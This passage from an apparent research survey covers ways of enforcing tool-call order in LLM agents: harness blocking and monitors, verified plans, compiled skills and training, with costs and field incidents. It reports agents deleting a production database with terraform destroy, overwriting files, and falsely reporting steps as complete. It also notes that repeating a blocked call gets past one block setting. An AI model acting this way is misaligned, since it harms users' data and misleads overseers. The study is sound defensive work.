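Elkoussy and Perez used the rules from their arithmetic benchmark to block calls in two ways. In the "block-and-warn" setting, the harness blocks a call that breaks a rule and sends the model the reason. If the model immediately repeats the identical call, the harness allows it. In the "soft-block" setting, the harness ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

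The table gives the average compliance score and the share of correct answers:

| Model | Compliance: no blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct: no blocking | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
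| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models but lowered the share of correct answers for five. The average share still rose by two percentage points because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the warnings kept some models going when they would otherwise have stopped too early.

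According to the paper's text, soft-block is the worst setting for four models, but in the tables it has the lowest compliance for three and the fewest correct answers for five.

Enforcing the order can make an agent less accurate. With block-and-warn, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed the global sequence check in 66% of its runs, up from 15% without blocking, but its correct answers fell from 94% to 71%. Most of its original departures from the sequence were probably harmless, so the harness was often blocking calls that would have led to the right answer.

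The exception for repeated calls makes block-and-warn unsuitable for refunds, because a model can make the payment by repeating the blocked call. In the experiment, models repeated the blocked call after only about 1% of the warnings about the global sequence.

### Stopping halfway through a transaction

Ending a run can also cause harm if the agent has already changed something. Suppose a customer wants to swap the headphones in an unshipped order for a different pair. The agent cancels her order and then tries to place the new one without checking the stock. The harness blocks this three times and ends the run. Each block was correct, but the customer now has no headphones on order, and the first pair may have sold out.

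Blocking a single call can leave the same gap if the agent finds no permitted way to continue. Elkoussy and Perez warn that both kinds of intervention can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Their experiment couldn't measure this harm because its arithmetic tools have no state. They list blocking, warning, undoing earlier steps and calling in a human as possible responses, and say the right one depends on the use.

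A better sequencing rule can sometimes prevent the problem. If the rule requires the stock check before the cancellation, and not just before the new order, the harness stops the agent while the original order still exists. To write such a rule, a developer has to consider the whole transaction rather than each call separately.

### Checking a plan before the first call

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. The agent writes its plan as a small program with steps, tool calls and branches. One faulty plan looks up an airline reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if the booking was made within the past 24 hours. It never checks whether the customer has already flown part of the trip, in which case the policy forbids cancelling.

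A program verifier called Dafny tests three things:

- Every call meets the tool's precondition, given what the earlier steps have established.
- The plan can't get stuck before it reaches an end.
- Every path through the plan follows the policy rules.

The cancellation plan fails on the policy rules, so the model receives a diagnosis and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes completely, the agent uses the best partial one, with warnings about the rules that the verifier couldn't confirm.

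During the run, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan but may depart from them, so a monitor checks every proposed call against the rules, as in AGENT-C. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to decide how to continue.

The rules can also cover writes made without a prior read. He and colleagues give the example of a retail agent that processes a return without fetching the order and passes made-up data to the tool. In the airline tests, one rule requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so an agent that calls the lookup and then invents an amount still breaks the rule. The main results combine all kinds of violation, so they don't show how often agents wrote data without reading it first.

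He and colleagues ran 207 tasks from τ²-bench and Toolathlon, a set of long tasks with files, documents and terminals. Soteria had no violations with any of the four models. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks that the unguarded agent completed, the percentage it completed without a violation (in parentheses), and the percentage completed with Soteria:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
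| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 (34.0) → 60.0 | 27.2 (20.2) → 35.1 | 11.6 (2.3) → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 (28.0) → 62.0 | 37.7 (34.2) → 45.6 | 14.0 (2.3) → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 (30.0) → 70.0 | 38.6 (31.6) → 56.1 | 16.3 (4.7) → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 (52.0) → 88.0 | 53.5 (46.5) → 90.4 | 30.2 (11.6) → 18.6 |

On the customer-service tasks, agents completed more with Soteria than without it, even when tasks completed with a violation are counted. But the agents without Soteria may have performed below their ability. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 53.5% of the retail tasks, while Kamath and colleagues measured 76.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a similar set. Part of the difference may arise because He and colleagues ran the models with low reasoning effort.

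On Toolathlon, both Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria. Without a guard, Opus 4.6 completed 13 of 43 tasks, 5 of them without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 8. Whether this is an improvement depends on which rules the agent broke in the other 8 tasks it completed without a guard. For example, one rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. If the agent wrote the correct file and skipped only this step, the violation did not harm the user.

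The monitor was responsible for most of the compliance. In a separate test on the airline tasks, agents with unverified plans committed 13 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 27 with Gemini 3 Flash. Verifying the plans only reduced these to 10 and 24, probably because the agents could still depart from them. Only the monitor reduced both to zero. But a monitor that only blocks calls can't make an agent read a file back, whereas the verifier can reject a plan that omits this step.

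### Turning the procedure into a program

*SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) takes the choice of order away from the model. Its system starts with a skill, a text file of instructions for a recurring task. A language model extracts the skill's requirements and arranges them as a graph of operations. Software checks the graph and turns it into a program using fixed rules. The program then makes the tool calls and asks a model only for the judgments that the skill leaves open.

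One skill for handling American health data requires a check that an outside company has signed a particular agreement before it is sent a patient's information. In the compiled program, a model decides whether the text contains protected health information. If it does, the program looks up the agreement and sends the text only if the agreement is valid. The model can't skip the lookup after classifying the text as protected, but if it misclassifies the text, the program takes the wrong branch.

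Similarly, in a compiled refund procedure, the model would extract the order number from the customer's message, and the program would call `find_user`, `get_order` and `check_entitlement`. The program would call `issue_refund` only if `check_entitlement` returned "entitled".

Dantanarayana and colleagues tested 11 skills in which following the procedure is part of the task, with three tasks per skill and three runs per task. When agents read the skill as text, they met between 26% and 54% of its requirements on average, depending on the model. When Claude Opus 5 compiled the skills into programs, all four models met 100% of the requirements, including Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. With programs compiled by two other models, the agents met between 96.4% and 100%.

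GPT-5 judged whether each run met the requirements, using a reference list that experts had reviewed. The judge had access to the program as well as the trace, so it may have given credit for a step because it appeared in the code. The score also combines missing steps with steps in the wrong order, so the improvement in order alone is unknown.

On SkillsBench, a wider set of tasks scored by whether the agent succeeds, compilation raised the pass rate by 3.5 to 35.7 percentage points. This is better evidence that the programs help the agent complete tasks and don't just satisfy a list of requirements.

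If the compiling model misreads the skill, the program repeats the mistake in every run. The program also can't depart from its procedure when a customer asks for something unusual. A developer can leave part of a task to an agent, but the agent then chooses the order of calls for that part.

### Training a model to follow procedures

Elkoussy and Perez also used their compliance score to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model made 16 attempts at each of 300 short procedures, and training made the better attempts more likely. Compliance counted for half of the reward, and a correct answer and similarity to the reference trace each counted for a quarter.

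| Test | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full benchmark | 0.56 | 0.78 | 13% | 57% |
| Two kinds of procedure left out of training | 0.63 | 0.80 | 8% | 46% |
| Familiar procedures with new tool names | 0.65 | 0.77 | 23% | 62% |

On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from about 50 to 9. The original model had often cycled through the tools without making progress. The trained model's success with new tool names suggests that it learned more than fixed sequences of names.

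The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the compliance score, because it didn't include a model trained only on correct answers for comparison. The paper also doesn't report the sequence and pair-order checks separately. After training, the model still got every task with nested loops and branches wrong, and on a simpler nested loop its correct answers fell from 6 out of 7 to 1. Elkoussy and Perez trained only one small model, and only on arithmetic tools.

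A trained model can also still break any rule. A compliance score of 0.78 on arithmetic tasks gives a shop no useful limit on how often the model might pay a refund too early. Training may reduce how often the harness has to block a call, but the shop would still need the harness to check.

### What the approaches cost

| Approach | Choices left to the model | Work for the developer | Computation |
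| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking calls (AGENT-C) | Any permitted order | Formal rules and functions that read the tools' state | 44% more time than no guard with Qwen3-32B on ordinary tasks |
| Verified plan and blocking (Soteria) | Any permitted order, with the plan as advice | 24 to 41 rules per benchmark, tool contracts and reusable partial plans | 1.7 to 6.7 times the unguarded cost in customer service, and less than the unguarded cost on Toolathlon |
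| Compiled program (SIGIL) | Only what the procedure leaves open | A clear written procedure, compiled again after each change | 21% to 45% fewer tokens for three models and 113% more for Llama-3.1-8B, excluding compilation |
| Training (AgentLTL) | All | Training tasks with rules and reference traces | About 317 GPU-hours for the 4-billion-parameter model, then no guard to run |

Soteria has more overhead in conversations because the agent makes a new plan at every turn. Llama-3.1-8B used more tokens with SIGIL because the program made it complete steps it had previously skipped. AGENT-C's overhead depends on whether it can access the model's probabilities. When Kamath and colleagues made Qwen3-8B start again after each rejected call, as a commercial model has to, it used 31% more input tokens and 67% more output tokens on the retail tasks.

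Language models can do much of the rule writing, but people still have to check the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into AGENT-C's language, and Qwen3-8B achieved the same compliance and success rate with these rules as with the handwritten ones. For Soteria, a model drafted the rules, and He and colleagues reviewed them clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. When they later examined the results, they still found wrong and missing rules, which they corrected.

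A shop needs these systems mainly for rules that no single tool can check. It could also combine them, using a compiled program for refunds and an agent for the rest of the conversation. The harness would then check the agent's calls against the shop's other rules.

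## Reports from working systems

Few accounts of agents in real use give the order of the tool calls. The most detailed one comes from the owner of a database that an agent deleted.

### A deleted database

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026), Alexey Grigorev describes how the coding agent Claude Code deleted the system behind his online course platform, DataTalks.Club, in February 2026. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the resources it manages. `terraform plan` shows the changes Terraform would make, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed in the state file.

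| Step | What happened | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent ran `plan` and `apply` while the state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. | Terraform had no record of the existing system and began to create a new one. Grigorev noticed the long list of resources and cancelled, but some duplicates already existed. |
| 2 | The agent looked for the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and started deleting them. | It reported that it had identified them. |
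| 3 | Grigorev copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer, and the agent unpacked it. | The old file, which listed the production system, replaced the current one. |
| 4 | The agent decided that `destroy` would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates through Amazon's tool. | The command completed and deleted the production system, including the database and its automatic backups. |

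The agent ran the last two steps in the wrong order. Before it unpacked the archive, the state file probably listed only the duplicates, so running `destroy` then would have done what the agent intended. Violating a state dependency often produces an error message, but here it didn't, because `destroy` works with any state file.

Grigorev discovered the loss when he found the course platform offline. Amazon restored the database 24 hours later from a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. He had been watching and had caught the first mistake, but he didn't notice the agent unpacking the archive, and running `destroy` seemed logical to him.

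He blames himself and no longer lets the agent run Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. A narrower measure would have been an order rule:

G( destroy → ( ¬state_changed S plan_reviewed ) )

This requires someone to have reviewed the planned deletions before every `destroy`, with no change to the state file since the review. It has the same form as the shop's rule against stale checks, but it is harder to enforce. The agent probably ran all these commands through one shell tool, so a check of tool names could not distinguish them. Even a check of the commands themselves would have to treat unpacking this archive as a change to the state file.

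### A folder that didn't exist

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the contents of a directory into a new subdirectory. According to *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, the agent ran `mkdir` to create the folder, did not detect that the command had failed, and went on to move the files. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file to the folder's name, so each later file overwrote the one before it. The incident summary says that all but one file was lost. Attempts to reverse the moves failed, and the agent acknowledged an "unacceptable, irreversible failure".

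The agent ran `mkdir` before the moves, so a test that checked only the names of the commands would have passed. But `mkdir` had not succeeded. The shop's agent makes the same kind of error when it refunds an order after the check returns "not entitled". Listing the directory's contents before the first move would have revealed the problem.

### Prices quoted without research

Anthropic had an agent based on Claude run a small shop. When customers became interested in metal cubes, the agent quoted prices "without doing any research" and sold some items below cost. The agent needed a rule to look up the cost before quoting a price. No single tool can enforce this rule, because the agent quotes the price in a message.

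In the next phase, the agent could always see what it had paid for the items in its inventory. Anthropic also gave it a web browser for checking prices, but it still couldn't make payments, so it had to consult a human before buying anything. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the key change was a procedure that required the agent to research and calculate prices. The shop's finances improved, but Anthropic made several changes together, so the improvement can't be attributed to this procedure alone.

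### The aircraft turnaround agents

The IT company Cognizant built a system of agents to coordinate the 20 steps of preparing an aircraft for its next flight. The steps, which include connecting ground power and refuelling, have strict dependencies. Cognizant's *Building & Debugging a Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports failures that occurred during the system's development, not incidents with aircraft in service.

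In the original design, a manager agent made a single call to an operator agent, whose instructions contained all 20 steps. The operator often stopped after the first successful task and reported that all 20 steps were complete. In other runs, it reported intermediate steps as complete when it hadn't made the necessary calls. The manager had no record of the individual steps, so it couldn't detect either failure.

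An agent that stops early doesn't break an ordering rule, but one that skips a step and then carries out another that depends on it does. Cognizant doesn't say how often this happened. In the benchmark of Anand and colleagues, skipped calls were also much more common than calls in the wrong order. In 21% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures on the benchmark's cabin-safety tasks, the model wrote text and called no tools at all.

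Cognizant also found that a coordinating agent might continue before a slow sub-agent had finished. This is a clearer order failure, because the next step starts before the result it depends on is available. The order would look correct in a trace that recorded only when each call started.

Cognizant changed the design so that the manager works through the 20 steps itself. Each critical action has a validation gate that requires a particular result, such as a status containing "connected", and retries if the result is different. The system also stores its progress outside the conversation. The gates can guarantee the order only if code, rather than the model, applies them.

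### The case studies at BMW

Kohl and colleagues describe two BMW agents but don't report that either made calls in the wrong order. One of them, the driver-assistance agent, was a proof of concept. Its tests executed 135 of 136 statements, according to the published coverage report, but the published test for changing a phone number doesn't check the order of the calls.

One test requires an agent that investigates cloud failures to consult the system's architecture before the logs. Starting with the logs could give the engineers extra rounds of analysis and make them less willing to use the agent. Another test requires the agent to trace a fault back through several services to its origin. These tests show that the engineers considered the order important enough to check, but not how often the agent got it wrong.

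The engineers also record traces in production and say this helps them spot unexpected behaviour quickly. They give no counts and acknowledge that measuring the benefits would require a large study comparing development with and without such tests.

### The ToolUniverse audit

Working systems can also fail when a tool returns incomplete information without an error. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such failures in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and software. They counted a call as a silent failure if it appeared to succeed but returned insufficient information for the task, and nothing adequately disclosed the problem to the agent or user.

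The audit worked like this:

1. The researchers sampled 63 main tools, each of which is a database or other scientific resource.
2. A language model compared their documentation, web pages and programming interfaces, and listed possible failures.
3. An agent received queries designed to trigger each one. If the first query produced the failure, the agent received four more. Otherwise, it received two more.
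4. A language model judged the traces.
5. Two of the researchers repeated and checked the tests for 15 of the main tools, 198 test cases in all.

Of the 91 confirmed silent failures, 52 arose in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the wrappers, the code that makes those interfaces available to the agent. The other 14 arose in the databases themselves or in the agent's interpretation, or had no clear location.

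The 91 failures make up 46% of the test cases, but the researchers wrote each query to provoke a suspected problem, so this isn't a failure rate for ordinary use. They warn against treating the proportions as representative. They describe the choice of the 15 tools as random in one passage and as based on documented candidate failures in another.

None of the published examples is an order failure. The most common problems were missing data (38 occurrences) and problems with searching, filtering and ranking (20). For example, a search of a database with more than 61,000 entries returns at most 1,000 of them. The example closest to an order failure comes from Reactome, a database of biological pathways. One of its services identifies humans by the number 9606 and another by 48892, so an agent that uses both must convert the number before the second call. Singh and colleagues classify this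 as a gap in the programming interface, and they don't report an agent making the calls in the wrong order.

Tool calls made in the correct order can still lead to a wrong result if one of them fails silently. Suppose the shop's entitlement check looks for earlier refunds but receives only the first page of the customer's records. It misses a refund on the second page and returns "entitled", so the agent pays again. The trace satisfies the refund rule because a positive check came before the payment. A test of the call order can't detect this error, but a unit test that runs the check on a long customer history can.

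### Testimony from users and engineers

Some reports describe plausible order failures but provide little evidence. A practitioner's post on tianpan.co describes an agent that sends a notification about a new record before creating it. The receiving system can't find the record, and the developers spend a week investigating what looks like an unreliable test. The post doesn't name a company or include a trace, and it provides no data to support the frequencies it gives for three call orders (92%, 6% and 2%).

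In a post on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11 reports losing code to a command that Google's coding agent wrote. The command apparently opened files for writing, which empties them, before reading them. Someone who replied couldn't reproduce the fault. If the report is right, the wrong order was inside a single tool call, so a trace assertion that compares separate calls wouldn't detect it.

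Better-known incidents often have causes other than the order of calls. In 2026, an agent working for PocketOS deleted a production database and its backups, but Pignati, in *The 9-Second Post-Mortem*, attributes this to a single call. That call would have been wrong at any point in the run. Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in March 2026, and internal documents linked a series of incidents to changes made with AI. But according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed an agent's inaccurate advice. Excluding cases like these, the other deleted database and the overwritten files are the only two incidents here with a documented sequence of commands.

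### Why field evidence is scarce

An order failure that does no harm, such as a premature refund to an entitled customer, usually leaves no sign. A dashboard that shows the share of successful calls would show 100% for such a run, and it would count even a destructive call such as `terraform destroy` as a success. The agent's final answer may look normal too. OpenAI gives the example of a system that bypasses a required review but still produces a plausible recommendation, so that only the trace reveals the missing review. In tests by Quan and colleagues, the final state didn't reveal the violation in about 60% of the runs that had one.

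Model providers process many tool calls but can't always tell which ones belong together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 calls made through the company's public API. Anthropic had no reliable way to group them into sessions, so it "cannot reconstruct how individual actions compose into longer sequences". For example, it could estimate that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, but not how many of those came before a required check.

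Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its product Claude Code. Privacy rules prevent its researchers from reading the sessions, so a language model classifies them. The model could in principle look for tool calls made in the wrong order, but people mostly use Claude Code for programming, so the results would provide little evidence about such failures in refunds.

The businesses that run the agents can find these failures more easily because they can record both the calls and their own rules. But they have reasons not to publish what they find, since the traces contain customers' messages and account details and the failures are embarrassing. The two incidents with a documented sequence both involve coding agents, probably because users of those agents could see the commands on their own computers and were free to publish them.

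Details also disappear when others retell an incident. The AI-generated summary of the Grigorev incident in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) mentions destructive Terraform commands during a migration but omits the replacement of the state file. Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a setup mistake on a new laptop, which did start the chain of events. A researcher who relied on either description would probably not classify the case as an order failure.

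Even a published trace may mislead investigators about the cause of a failure. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) notes that software between the model and the tool can change a call on the way. If the trace doesn't record what each component received, an investigator may blame the model for a call it never issued. The paper reports that language models judging ordinary failure logs reached an agreement score of at most 0.04, compared with 0.77 for its own method, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

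The available reports show that agents with real permissions make valid tool calls in a harmful order, and that an operator can watch this happen without recognising it. They don't show how often it happens, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs that went well. The reports are also skewed towards spectacular losses, because cases such as refunding an entitled customer too early go unreported.

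A shop could provide much better evidence, without publishing any conversations, by reporting how many refunds its agent paid in a month and how many of those had no earlier positive check for the same order. The short program that checks the refund rule could compute both numbers from stored traces.
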